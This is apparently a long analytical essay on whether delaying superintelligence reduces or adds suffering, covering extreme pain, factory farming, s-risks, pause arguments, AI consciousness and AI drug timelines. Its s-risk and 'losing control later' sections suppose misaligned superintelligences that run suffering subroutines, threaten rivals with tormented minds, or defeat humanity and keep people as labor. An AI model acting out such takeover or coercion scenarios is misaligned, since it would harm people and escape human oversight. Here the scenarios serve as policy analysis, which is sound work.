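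Large totals can hide the worst cases. About three million people get cluster headaches, attacks of stabbing pain behind one eye that can last three hours and come several times a day for weeks. Patients in a survey of 1,604 rated the pain 9.7 out of 10 on average, while those who had also given birth rated labor 7.2. *Quantifying the global burden of extreme pain* estimates that patients together spend 13,600 person-years each year in pain of at least nine out of ten. A reader noted that the later research paper lowered this to 8,569. Both figures come from simulations, and the evidence on how intense the attacks are comes from a few small diary studies.

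People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals in 2024, about eleven for every person alive, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts*, which uses United Nations data. Some countries report incompletely, and Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* notes that the official total leaves out the male chicks that egg producers kill. Green Queen, a food industry news site, reports an estimate that 74% of farmed land animals, about 23 billion at any moment, live on factory farms. Most of these animals are chickens. Chickens bred for meat typically live about six weeks in crowded sheds and grow so fast that many have trouble walking. Many laying hens spend their lives in cages.

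Fishing kills many more animals. In *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually*, Mood and Brooke (2024) divide the weight of the catch by the typical weight of each species, and estimate that fishing catches 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish a year. The real number is higher, because official figures omit illegal fishing and the fish that crews throw back. Crews do not stun most of the catch, so many fish suffocate. Fish detect harmful stimuli and appear to feel bad as a result, though nobody knows how bad. According to Sentient Media's *How many animals are killed for food every day*, fish farms kill another 211 to 339 million fish a day, which is roughly 80 to 120 billion a year.

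Nobody has a good estimate of how much animals suffer in the wild, though Knutsson and Vinding think many more suffer severely there than on farms. A cod can lay millions of eggs in a season, and in a stable population only about two of her offspring will live to breed. Most of the others starve or get eaten soon after hatching. If newly hatched fish can suffer, wild suffering may far exceed all the suffering that people cause, but if they can't, the total could be much smaller. The same uncertainty applies to insects, which number in the quintillions.

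### One year of delay, scored twice

Suppose, very optimistically, that a successful launch would immediately end disease and factory farming, so that a year's delay means one more year of both. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025) counts the years of healthy life that people lose to early death and to illness, weighting each illness by its severity. The total for 2023 was 2.8 billion years, with 1.81 billion lost to early death and 990 million (range 756 million to 1.28 billion) to illness and disability.

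The suffering-focused score assumes that only felt suffering counts. If the 73 million people with serious health-related suffering each have about a hundred days of it, the total is about 20 million years. The last row assumes, purely for illustration, that each wild fish takes ten minutes to die and that AI would end fishing too.

| What a year of delay prolongs | Life-years view | Strict suffering-focused view |
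|---|---|---|
| Early deaths, at ordinary lifespans | 1.81 billion years | No weight of their own |
| Early deaths, if AI would give people 1,400 more years | About 87 billion years | No weight of their own |
| Illness and disability | 990 million years | Only the severe part |
| Serious health-related suffering | Mostly included in the row above | About 20 million years |
| Life on factory farms | Usually nothing | 23 billion animal-years |
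| Deaths of wild fish | Usually nothing | 21 to 42 million fish-years |

On the life-years view, a delay is bad mainly because people die, while on the strict suffering-focused view, almost all of the measured harm is to animals on farms. Those 23 billion animals are surely not in agony all day, but if they suffer severely for one hour in every 24, the total is still about a billion animal-years, some fifty times the human figure. The human figure would be larger only if a chicken's year on a factory farm contained less suffering than about eight hours of a person's serious illness. Someone who, like Ryder, refuses to add up different individuals' suffering can also reject the comparison, and might start with cluster headaches instead.

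The life-years score gives each illness a weight between 0, for full health, and 1, for death, so a year of the worst pain imaginable can never count for more than a year of lost life. *Quantifying the global burden of extreme pain* explores a much steeper scale. If the worst pain is 10,000 times as bad as the mildest, cluster headaches are a bigger problem than migraine, which affects 1.16 billion people.

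The two views also differ on what a delay achieves. Suppose a year of waiting lowers the chance that a launch kills everyone by one percentage point. If the average person has 40 years left, and we ignore any extra years from AI, this saves 3.2 billion expected years of life. That is slightly more than the 2.8 billion lost to the delay, so the life-years view narrowly favors waiting. On the strict suffering-focused view, a painless extinction is no loss, so waiting achieves nothing and adds 23 billion animal-years on farms. Many people will see this as another reason to reject the strict view. The result also assumes that an AI that killed everyone would not create any suffering, and that a successful launch would close the farms.

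### Whether people would use AI this way

A superintelligence might design a non-addictive painkiller as strong as morphine, work out why some people stay depressed for decades, or find a way to grow meat from cells for less than the price of chicken. Many of those who benefited would be among the worst off alive, so people who put suffering first have good reason to want these advances soon, perhaps sooner than a cure for ageing.

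Yet people could already end much of this suffering but haven't. Morphine is cheap and off patent, and WHO has listed it as an essential medicine since 1977. In *Towards opioid access without excess*, Rosa, Knaul and colleagues (2025) report that more than 50 million people with serious health-related suffering in low- and middle-income countries lack proper access to opioid pain relief, while the richest tenth of countries have 90% of the world's opioid medicines. They mainly blame bad policy. Governments fear addiction, with some reason after North America's opioid crisis, and drug companies earn little from morphine. Happier Lives Institute's *Global priority* also cites poorly trained health workers and fragile supply chains, but describes organizations that have improved access in India and Uganda.

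A new painkiller would run into some of the same obstacles. If it weren't addictive, governments would lose their main reason for restricting it, which could help a lot. But a company would probably own the patent and sell the drug first in rich countries. Care for depression is also scarce. Only about 9% of people with depression or anxiety receive minimally adequate treatment, according to a psychologist consulted by Science Media Centre Spain. AI could make therapy much cheaper, though this might not require anything close to superintelligence.

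Existing medicine isn't good enough for some patients. *A landscape analysis of clinical trials in cancer pain management* reports that pain remains poorly controlled in nearly a third of cases, although some of those patients lack access to existing drugs. Only 5% of cluster headache patients who had used opioids called them very or completely effective. Psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, looks more promising. In one small study, 22 of 26 users said it had stopped attacks, but patients in most countries cannot get it legally. Better science and a change in the law would both help these patients.

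Most people who buy meat could eat beans instead, so factory farming doesn't persist for lack of technology. Yet the number of land animals slaughtered rose by 1.85% in 2024, more than twice as fast as the human population. This suggests that people wouldn't ask an AI to end factory farming, but also that persuasion has achieved little and technology might do better. Cars freed horses from hauling goods through cities, though nobody built them for the horses' sake, and cheap meat substitutes might empty chicken sheds in the same way. On the other hand, AI could help farmers raise chickens more cheaply, and people usually eat more meat as they get richer. Launching an AI that cured human diseases but left farming alone could even add to animal suffering, because the people it saved would each go on eating about eleven land animals a year.

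The expected harm to farmed animals from a year's delay is therefore 23 billion animal-years multiplied by the chance that launching a year earlier would end factory farming a year earlier. If that chance is 10%, the expected harm is 2.3 billion animal-years. Delay would do even less harm if, as Ord proposes, people keep developing narrower and safer tools while superintelligence is delayed, since they might produce good painkillers and meat substitutes.

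A launch could also create new suffering, for instance if the AI economy contained huge numbers of minds that could feel pain. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed on Earth. Knutsson and Vinding think that people who prioritize reducing suffering, and who expect most future suffering to come from s-risks, will tend to make preventing them a key priority. These people would want to know whether a delay makes s-risks less likely before they count the suffering it prolongs for today's patients and chickens.

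## Whether delay reduces the suffering that advanced AI could cause

A year's delay leaves about 23 billion animals on factory farms for another year, but a badly designed superintelligence could create far more suffering. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, start from Bostrom's figure of 10²⁵ minds per star. If one in a million of those minds were in agony, that would be 10¹⁹ minds around a single star, about 400 million times the number of animals on factory farms. Someone who puts suffering first and takes such figures seriously will worry more about whether delay makes these outcomes more or less likely than about another year of factory farming.

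### How advanced AI could create suffering

An s-risk could come true in a future where nearly everyone was happy, if the population were so large that the unhappy few suffered more in total than all the creatures in Earth's history. A utilitarian might accept such a future for the sake of the happy majority. But Sotala and Gloor point out that even a utilitarian would reject a future in which miserable lives outnumbered happy ones across all of time, so people with very different values have reason to prevent the worst cases.

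DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, distinguishes suffering that agents cause by accident, suffering they inflict on purpose, and suffering that no agent causes, such as suffering in the wild. Many of Sotala and Gloor's examples are accidents. Animals probably evolved pain because it helps them learn to avoid damage. A superintelligence that needed billions of worker programs might build something like pain into them for the same reason, and if it were indifferent to suffering, it would have no reason to look for a design that caused less of it. Writers on the subject call such programs suffering subroutines.

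These workers might not feel pleasure to offset their suffering. On one psychological theory, fear and disgust prompt specific useful responses, while joy leads individuals to play, explore and develop their abilities. An AI that wanted obedient workers might have little use for joy. Even an AI with utilitarian goals could create suffering subroutines if it took the astronomical waste argument literally. It might launch ships run by suffering programs because designing painless ones would take longer.

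Another possible accident is what Bostrom calls mind crime. To predict how people behave, an AI might simulate them in so much detail that the simulated people were conscious, experiment on them and then delete them. It might also rerun the evolution of life on Earth in simulation to learn how often intelligent species appear, and all the starvation and predation would happen again.

Powerful agents might also create suffering on purpose. An AI in a dispute with a rival that cared about suffering could threaten to create millions of tormented minds unless the rival gave way. Sotala and Gloor warn that such threats could undermine the otherwise attractive safeguard of giving an AI a simple backup goal, such as reducing suffering, in case its main goal is faulty. If several superintelligences existed, the backup goal would give the others a reason to cause or threaten suffering to get their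 way.

An AI that got human values almost right could cause more suffering than one that got them completely wrong, because an AI with goals unrelated to people may have no reason to keep anyone alive. Some Victorians opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because the drugs might cause improper dreams, and an AI that learned its values from them might have enforced painful childbirth forever. Suffering could also result if an AI's makers told it to give everyone alive a galaxy to run as they liked, because some of those people would be sadists.

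### How it could prevent suffering

Some of these futures could come about without a superintelligence. Suppose companies could copy human minds into computers and put them to work, and anxious copies got more done than happy ones. Companies that treated their copies well would lose business to those that didn't. Everyone might dislike the result and still be unable to stop it, just as countries don't halve their armies even though they would all gain if they all did.

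Sotala and Gloor think a superintelligence with good aims is the most likely way to escape this kind of trap. It could become a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world with a single decision-maker at the highest level, and forbid cruelty everywhere. It might also design minds that respond to different degrees of pleasure and so never need pain, as the philosopher David Pearce suggests. Postponing such a system would delay this protection.

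There are also reasons to expect less suffering than these scenarios suggest. Hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake. Carl Shulman has argued that if a future civilization devoted even slightly more resources to producing pleasure than pain, and could make both equally intense, pleasure would outweigh pain overall. This would reassure a utilitarian, but not someone who thinks no amount of pleasure makes up for torture.

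### Tomasik's case for slowing down

The essayist Brian Tomasik, whose main moral concern is extreme suffering, made a case for delay in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013, revised 2015). Differential intellectual progress means advancing the knowledge that makes technology safer ahead of the knowledge that makes it more powerful.

Tomasik argues first that a team that fears losing a race to build AI will launch whatever can win, even if the system falls well short of what the team wanted. It has little time to add protections against suffering subroutines or simulations of conscious beings, and no reason to consider what other teams want. If the teams could slow down together, they might agree on an AI that gave each team much of what it cared about. People who care most about suffering are a small minority and would probably get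 nothing from a race, so they have a lot to gain from a compromise.

His second argument is that people should become wiser before they become more powerful. He imagines medieval Europeans coming close to building a general AI. Their rapid progress would have improved their beliefs and institutions somewhat, but less than the following centuries did, and they would have made worse decisions about what the machine should do.

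The third argument extends this to economic growth. If AI arrives once the world economy reaches a certain size, slower growth delays it. An economy growing at 4% a year doubles in about 18 years, and one growing at 2% takes 35. If people adapt to new technology partly by having time to get used to it, they will be wiser when AI arrives in the slower economy. Tomasik compares this to crystals, which have fewer defects when they grow slowly.

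He then gives several reasons to doubt this. Conditions today are fairly good by historical standards, and a long wait might end in something worse, such as another cold war. Growth may itself keep the peace, because one country's gain is more often another's loss when the world economy stagnates. A slump that led to war could even bring AI sooner, since governments at war spend heavily on military research.

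These objections apply more to slowing the whole economy than to slowing AI alone. Governments could limit the training of very large AI systems and still encourage trade, and a treaty setting those limits might also reduce the rivalry. Tomasik's worry about war is more serious if one country tries to force a pause on another.

He also warns against slowing selectively. If the people who want to think carefully slow down and everyone else carries on, the careful ones will have less influence over what gets built. If the United States slowed its technology and China did not, China would be more likely to control the future, which he thinks would be slightly worse because he sees China as less concerned with animal welfare. He expects differences in speed between countries to matter less than the speed of the whole world, because technology crosses borders and American military research tends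 to set the pace for others. But he is writing about technology in general, and selective slowing could matter much more in a race for superintelligence, where a lead of a few months might decide who controls the result.

More time and wisdom would not necessarily help people who put suffering first. Tomasik probably opposes shelters that would let humanity recover from near-extinction, because he expects the survivors to settle space without becoming any kinder. Suppose ten people support the shelters and one opposes them. If education raises these numbers to a thousand and a hundred, the majority grows from nine to nine hundred, and the shelters get built. The side that wants less suffering is then worse off, even though both sides have become better at pursuing their goals.

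In a list of his beliefs on his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik gives a 50% probability that faster technological innovation increases suffering in the far future, and a 47% probability that faster economic growth does. He describes most of the numbers in the list as quick guesses. With odds this close to even, the general argument for slower progress seems to have given him almost no guidance in the end, although his narrower point about AI races could still be right.

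### If people stay in control

Supporters of a pause often argue that extra time would make people more likely to keep control of AI. Magnus Vinding, Knutsson's co-author, questions whether this would reduce suffering. In *Thoughts on AI pause* (2024), he objects that the debate treats human control as good and loss of control as bad, although people could also create terrible futures. He cites Tomasik, who gives only a 52% probability that human-controlled AI would result in less suffering than uncontrolled AI.

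The suffering we should expect a delay to prevent depends on how confident we are that human control leads to less suffering. Suppose that futures with and without human control differ by 100 units of suffering, but we don't know which is worse. If we are 52% confident that human control is better, it prevents 0.52 × 100 − 0.48 × 100 = 4 units on average. A delay that makes human control ten percentage points more likely therefore prevents 0.4 units on average. If we were certain that human control was better, the same delay would prevent 10.

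| Confidence that human control means less suffering | Average effect of making human control 10 points likelier |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10 units less suffering |
| 75% | 5 units less |
| 52% | 0.4 units less |
| 50% | No change |
| 5% | 9 units more |

The last row is close to the view of Pablo Stafforini, who wrote his own version of Tomasik's list. In *My beliefs, updated*, he puts the probability that human control would mean less suffering at 5%, because he thinks uncontrolled AI would probably involve none, while a future run by people would involve some. He could still prefer the human future, because he expects it to contain much more happiness than suffering. But if only suffering counts, his estimate makes any delay that helps people keep control look harmful.

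Stafforini and Tomasik disagree partly about what an AI would do once people were gone. If the AI had no use for minds that can suffer, Stafforini would be right, and there would be no farmed animals either. If it ran a vast economy on subroutines that suffer, human control would probably be much better, since at least some people would object.

The calculation also assumes that the two possible mistakes are equally large. Suppose that human control would prevent 200 units of suffering if it is better and add 100 if it is worse. Even at 52% confidence that it is better, human control then prevents 56 units on average, and the delay prevents 5.6, fourteen times as much as before. Nobody has good estimates of these sizes, so a confidence close to 50% doesn't show that the choice is unimportant.

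A delay could also change how much suffering each kind of future contains. Suppose both contain about 1,000 units, and ten years of negotiation produce safeguards that cut this by 1% whoever ends up in control. The safeguards would prevent about 10 units, 25 times the 0.4 units prevented by the shift in control. Tomasik's argument about racing is mainly about safeguards of this kind, so he can consistently favor slowing a race while being almost undecided about human control. But such safeguards would have to keep working even if humans lost control. Designers might achieve this by building AIs that contain no detailed description of human values, because a small error in an AI that has one could make it minimize what people value instead of maximizing it.

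If a delay mainly prevents human extinction, people who put suffering first have another reason to doubt its value. Tomasik thinks there is a 72% chance that humanity will cause more suffering than it prevents if it spreads through space. On his view, a delay that saves humanity also makes a large and possibly cruel civilization more likely. Few people will consider this a good reason to risk extinction, but it makes the value of safety research less clear to a strict negative utilitarian.

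Vinding doesn't oppose a pause. He thinks a reasonable person could support one, but he doubts that most realistic pauses would clearly do good, and he thinks campaigners have better uses for their time, such as research on preventing the very worst AI outcomes. A pause could be good for the world and still be a poor cause for a small group that can do little to bring it about. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* also warns that pausing raises difficult questions, and recommends building up the field and studying neglected subjects such as artificial suffering.

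### Losing control later

*Less capable misaligned ASIs imply more suffering*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason for delay that applies even if people eventually lose control of AI. A very capable superintelligence might kill everyone within hours. A weaker one that could still win might fight a long war and then keep people alive as labor or raw material, much as people keep chickens because they can't yet make meat cheaply without them. So if control is going to fail, it would be better for it to fail later, when the AI is more capable.

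The writer admits that a weak AI might also fail visibly and frighten governments into acting, which would be very valuable. The argument is about how capable the AI is when control fails, so it supports a pause only if researchers use the time to learn how to control more capable systems. If a pause freezes AI at its present level and researchers learn nothing, control will fail at the same level as before, only later. The argument also mostly concerns the suffering of people on Earth. A more capable AI might spare them and then fill the galaxy with suffering subroutines.

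### Waiting to build machines that might feel

Some people want to delay artificial consciousness in particular. Tomasik suggested waiting until society is more humane, and imagined companies selling violent video games on the promise that the enemies are conscious. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger demanded a global ban until 2050 on all research that aims to create conscious machines or knowingly risks doing so. He called such machines' possible experiences "synthetic phenomenology".

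Metzinger regards the evolution of animals as a first explosion of suffering and wants to prevent a second one in machines. He argues that nobody should risk a huge and irreversible increase in suffering without very good reasons. Scientists have no good theory of consciousness or suffering, so they cannot calculate this risk, and he thinks it would be wrong to take it. He therefore proposes a ban until 2050 on research that could create suffering in machines. Meanwhile, he wants governments to fund research into the risk, and the results might end the ban early or extend it. He thinks this is urgent partly because pain might help AI systems learn faster, so companies could profit from creating it.

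He also proposes four conditions that a system must meet to suffer. It must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself, have some states that feel bad, and be unable to recognize those states as mere representations. If engineers could prevent any one of these, the system could not suffer. For example, they might build a conscious machine that registered damage without experiencing it as its own. Metzinger doesn't claim that a system that meets all four conditions must suffer, but he would give it moral consideration just in case.

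Metzinger acknowledges that the research he wants might produce the first artificial suffering. Vinding pointed out to him that understanding suffering better would also help anyone who wanted to cause it.

Krzanowski (2024), in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, objects that Metzinger's argument is a category mistake, like saying that the number two is blue. He says that people and animals exist and suffer, whereas conscious machines are imaginary, so we cannot infer facts about such machines from facts about us. This objection overlooks that Metzinger's argument requires only a serious possibility of suffering, and Krzanowski accepts that such suffering is logically possible. Metzinger doesn't say that every conscious machine would suffer, and his four conditions describe how one might not.

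Sunstein's objection to strict precaution works better here, since a ban might also do incalculable harm, including to the patients and animals it would fail to help. Metzinger himself allows exceptions for very good reasons, so this harm can be counted in the comparison.

It is also unclear whom the ban would cover. In *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, Butlin and Lappas (2025) note that the organizations training the largest models are the most likely to create consciousness, even if they aren't trying to. A ban that covers only people who set out to build conscious machines will therefore miss the most likely source. But if "knowingly risks" covers every company that has heard the warnings, the ban amounts to a pause on advanced AI until 2050, and Metzinger would have to defend all the downsides of such a pause.

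The chance of AI consciousness is hard to estimate, but some experts take it seriously. Butlin and Lappas report that in 2023 a large research team found no system with more than a few of fourteen signs of consciousness, but thought engineers could build systems with most of them using current techniques. That year, the philosopher David Chalmers suggested there was at least a 25% chance of conscious successors to language models within a decade. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025), a survey of the field, presents Metzinger's call as a focus of ethical concern about this research.

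Butlin and Lappas recommend that organizations make voluntary public commitments about their goals, their procedures and what they tell the public. Such commitments are easier to get than a global ban, but competition could weaken them. *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* (2026) proposes giving systems more protection as the signs of consciousness get stronger, partly because companies won't halt profitable research on their own. But researchers might have to hurt a system to find out whether it needed protection.

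Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, would avoid the problem by designing AI that no theory of consciousness could apply to. His model case is a giant table that lists an answer to every possible input. It does almost no internal processing, so it could be conscious only under a theory based on behavior alone, and Hoel thinks such theories fail for other reasons. Nobody could build such a table for a capable AI, but he suggests moving real systems closer to it, or breaking up their processing so that unified experience is unlikely. He expects even companies that would never admit their models might be conscious to use such designs as a precaution.

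If this worked without making AI much less useful, it would remove a large part of the case for Metzinger's ban. Hoel has only begun the research, though, so a short delay could be worthwhile if it gave companies time to adopt the designs. Adopting them would not stop a superintelligence that people had lost control of from building suffering workers of its own.

### Which kind of delay would help

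Others would rather change the goals of AI policy. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* (2026) proposes judging AI rules partly by how much suffering they prevent, including that of animals and digital minds. Policies designed to stop cyberattacks or extinction might need changes to do this well. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, Leighton and Veldran (2026) are especially worried about AI that faithfully carries out people's current values, since it might expand factory farming and make it permanent. They want developers to assess how their systems affect suffering, and governments to cooperate on preventing it.

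On this approach, people deciding whether to support a pause would look at its terms. The table sets out the facts that matter most.

| Question | Delay is likelier to reduce suffering if | Delay is likelier to add suffering if |
|---|---|---|
| Who slows down? | All the leading developers do | Only the careful ones do |
| What happens during the wait? | Developers agree on safeguards for animals and digital minds | More rivals catch up, and conflict gets likelier |
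| How easily can programs suffer? | Easily, so uncontrolled AI would create a lot of suffering | Rarely, so uncontrolled AI would create little |
| Do people become kinder? | Yes, before they settle space | No, and they take factory farming with them |

Governments can do the most about the first two questions. A delay could give several groups time to build superintelligence, and if their systems then threatened each other, the result might be worse than if one group had built it first. An enforced worldwide halt would reduce this danger, though other countries could still build data centers and catch up on published research while it lasted. Delay is therefore much easier to justify as part of an international agreement that protects animals and digital minds than as a pause by a few careful companies.

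Someone who prioritizes reducing suffering and cannot get such an agreement has little reason to prefer a longer wait. They may do better to push for painless designs and rules against cruelty to digital minds, which would help whether superintelligence came early or late.

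## How many lives faster AI would save

The 62 million deaths a year are roughly an upper limit on the lives lost to a one-year delay in AI. Estimating the actual number requires knowing what people die of and forecasting how quickly AI could find new treatments and how long those treatments would take to reach patients.

### What people die of

WHO's *The top 10 causes of death* (2026) puts deaths in 2023 at 61 million and attributes 33 million of them to ten causes. The table lists seven of these causes, with a rough judgment of what would prevent more of the deaths.

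| Cause | Deaths in 2023 | What would prevent more of them |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease from narrowed arteries | 9.5 million | Mostly existing drugs and less smoking |
| Stroke | 6.8 million | Mostly the same |
| Chronic obstructive lung disease | 3.6 million | Cleaner air and less smoking, but no cure exists |
| Lung infections such as pneumonia | 2.7 million | Existing vaccines, antibiotics and oxygen |
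| Dementia | 2.1 million | New discoveries |
| Diabetes | 2.0 million | Existing drugs and better diets |
| Lung cancer | 1.8 million | Less smoking, and new discoveries |

These totals are less certain than they look. According to WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026), countries supplied meaningful information on the cause of only about 12 million of the 61 million deaths, so researchers have to estimate the causes of the rest.

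More than half of the people who die each year are over 65, while nearly five million are children under five. In *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (2025), the average age at death is about 63 worldwide but under 40 in sub-Saharan Africa, where so many of the dead are infants. A cure for ageing would not help a baby with pneumonia, who needs oxygen and a cheap antibiotic.

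Existing medicine could prevent many deaths among older people too. In rich countries, deaths from heart disease fell by 18% and deaths from stroke by 26% between 2000 and 2023, even as their populations aged. In lower-middle-income countries, deaths from heart disease roughly doubled. Tackling known risks, such as obesity and high blood sugar, could prevent nearly half of all death and disability, according to research reported by Scimex.

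Someone who survives a heart attack at 70 may well die of dementia at 82. By a long-standing demographic estimate, curing every cancer would add only about three years to life expectancy in a rich country, because the patients saved would soon die of something else. Very large gains in life expectancy require a treatment for ageing itself, which does not exist.

Superintelligence might also help deliver treatments, by making countries richer or running their health systems better. But people who lack an antibiotic that costs a few cents don't need a scientific discovery, and governments could save many of them during a pause. Discoveries can also take a long time to reach patients. Rich countries have had effective combinations of HIV drugs since 1996, yet it took from 2000 to 2023 for worldwide HIV deaths to fall by 62%. In low-income countries, lung infections have killed more than 350,000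 people every year since 2000, with no clear decline.

### Fifty years of biology in five

The best-known optimistic forecast comes from Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects powerful AI to deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. By powerful AI he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, runs as millions of copies, and can plan and direct experiments as well as analyze the results. Such a system would probably be a little short of superintelligence.

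In Amodei's account, about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter cells, drives more than half of the progress in biology. The same few scientists often make several of these discoveries, so he thinks that skill matters more than luck. Scientists also tend to make them later than they could have. They had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He doubts that it could fit a century of progress into one year, because cells and animals take time to grow and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

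If Amodei is right, people would be able to treat nearly all infectious diseases, prevent Alzheimer's, cut cancer deaths by 95% or more, and live to about 150. Further advances might then come quickly enough for most people now alive to live as long as they wanted, though he says biology may not allow this. He expects perhaps half of the health benefits to reach the poorest countries within five to ten years. HIV is a discouraging precedent for this, but a one-time vaccine is much easier to distribute than daily pills.

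In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei notes that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process, and warns that a surge in AI-designed drugs would overwhelm it. He wants regulators to decide now when they will accept computer simulations in place of some animal tests, and when patients' existing medical data can replace a placebo group.

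Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, repeats that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He also calls on companies to slow down, because he thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. His company has a commercial interest in people believing the medical forecast, but the call for slower progress goes against that interest. Someone can therefore expect enormous medical benefits and still favor some delay.

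### AI-designed drugs in trials

The evidence so far comes from a handful of drugs. By October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, which collects trial registrations and company announcements.

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is the closest to approval among drugs developed with AI. In two large trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% of those on a placebo. AJMC (2026) reports that a quarter to a third of patients had completely clear skin, a result that used to require injections. The FDA should decide in early 2027. It is unclear how much AI contributed, because the chemists combined machine learning with ordinary physics simulations and targeted a protein already known to researchers.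 The research president of Nimbus, the company that found the drug, doesn't want to call it the first AI drug. The drug will prevent few deaths, since psoriasis rarely kills anyone.

Rentosertib, a pill for a fatal scarring of the lungs, has a better claim to the title. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 milliliters on the highest dose and fell by 20 on a placebo. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had started the final stage of testing, which will follow about 320 people at 47 Chinese hospitals and clinics for a year each. The trial registry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results.

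Insilico says it took about 18 months to go from choosing a protein to finishing the molecule, which it announced in early 2021. Proving that the molecule works will take more than eight years. Zasocitinib, which Nimbus identified in 2020, will have taken about seven years to reach an FDA decision. AI has shortened the early laboratory work, but the later steps take most of the time.

Other AI drugs have failed, including one from Verge Genomics for the nerve disease ALS, which got no further than an early trial. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that AI drugs have done better than others in phase 1, the small trials that test mainly for safety, but might lose this advantage later.

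The later phases of drug trials matter more than phase 1. About 70% of all drugs pass phase 1, 33% pass phase 2, which tests whether a drug seems to work, and 25% to 30% pass phase 3, which tests it on hundreds or thousands of people. So only six or seven drugs in a hundred pass all three. If every drug passed phase 1, eight to ten would. Doubling the success rate in phase 2 would raise the number to between twelve and fourteen, but AI will do that only if it helps scientists understand diseases, not just design safer molecules.

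This record is weak evidence of what a superintelligence could discover, because researchers chose these molecules with AI much weaker than today's. It is better evidence about testing, because finding out whether a drug protects lungs for a year takes a year, however capable its designer.

Amodei replies that trials are slow mostly because current drugs barely work, so doctors need thousands of patients to detect the benefit. Very effective drugs need smaller trials and get faster approval. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks two would have been enough. But so many people were catching the virus that a few months of testing could show whether the vaccines worked. It might take decades to prove that a drug slows ageing. Amodei recognizes this, and thinks the most important need may be a reliable measure of how fast a person is ageing, so that researchers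 don't have to wait for people to die.

### What a one-year delay costs

Suppose D people would die each year without superintelligence, and let f(t) be the share of those deaths that it prevents t years after launch. This share starts at zero and rises as treatments pass their trials and reach more countries. If the launch comes a year later, the whole curve moves a year to the right. The number of lives lost to the delay by year T is

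D × [f(1) − f(0)] + D × [f(2) − f(1)] + … + D × [f(T) − f(T − 1)] = D × f(T)

because every term except the last cancels with the next one. In the long run, a one-year delay therefore costs one year's worth of the full benefit, however slowly that benefit arrives. Trials and bad roads postpone the loss but don't reduce it.

The table shows the loss from a year's delay in three cases. In each, the benefit rises steadily for 20 years once it begins. In the first, AI prevents 90% of deaths, leaving mainly accidents and violence, and each person it saves lives another 75 years. In the second, it halves deaths from WHO's ten leading causes, and each person it saves lives another ten years. In the third, nothing changes for a decade, and then the second case begins. The last column shows how much a year's delay must lower the risk of extinction to save as many years of life as it loses, counting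 only people now alive.

| Assumption | Lives lost within 10 years | Lives lost in the end | Fall in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing solved | 28 million | 56 million | 0.5 points |
| Major diseases halved | 8 million | 16.5 million | 0.05 points |
| Little change for a decade | None | 16.5 million | 0.05 points |

If solving ageing gave people Bostrom's 1,400 years instead of 75, the last figure in the first row would be 0.7, close to the 0.8 that follows from Barnett's exchange rate. The figures in the other two rows are about ten times smaller, because each person saved gains only ten years. As in Bostrom's and Jones's models, the result depends mostly on how much longer people would live.

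Suppose someone thinks advanced AI has a 20% chance of solving ageing, a 50% chance of halving the major diseases, and a 30% chance of doing neither. They should expect a year's delay to lead to about 19 million more deaths, which is less than a third of the number of people who die each year. The 20% chance of solving ageing accounts for about nine-tenths of the expected years of life lost.

The people who lose most from a delay are mostly those who would otherwise have lived just long enough to get a new treatment. An example is a man who develops cancer in twelve years, when the cure is still in trials instead of at his hospital. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. By contrast, a woman of 85 with a few months to live would die before any new treatment reached her, even if the AI launched tomorrow.

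A delay could cause fewer deaths than the formula implies, for two reasons. Other research might provide part of the benefit anyway, so the delay would lose only what superintelligence would have added. Governments might also use the extra time to prepare. If a year's delay let them shorten the rollout from 20 years to 19, the delay would cause half as many deaths. But governments could prepare without a delay, so this doesn't make the delay harmless. Shortening the rollout by two years would save as many people as launching a year earlier, without the extra risk from a hurried launch. Training nurses and reforming drug trials now would help shorten it.

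The cost term c in the case for waiting until values are clearer therefore depends on a person's values and expectations about AI. For someone who counts only human deaths and thinks AI will do little to slow ageing, c may be a small fraction of what one would estimate from the daily death toll.

### What drug regulators have learned about delay

Regulators have faced a version of this choice for decades. Around 1960, companies in Europe and elsewhere sold thalidomide to pregnant women for morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had refused to approve it in the United States, and in 1962 Congress tightened the approval rules. For years afterwards, many new drugs reached American patients later than European ones.

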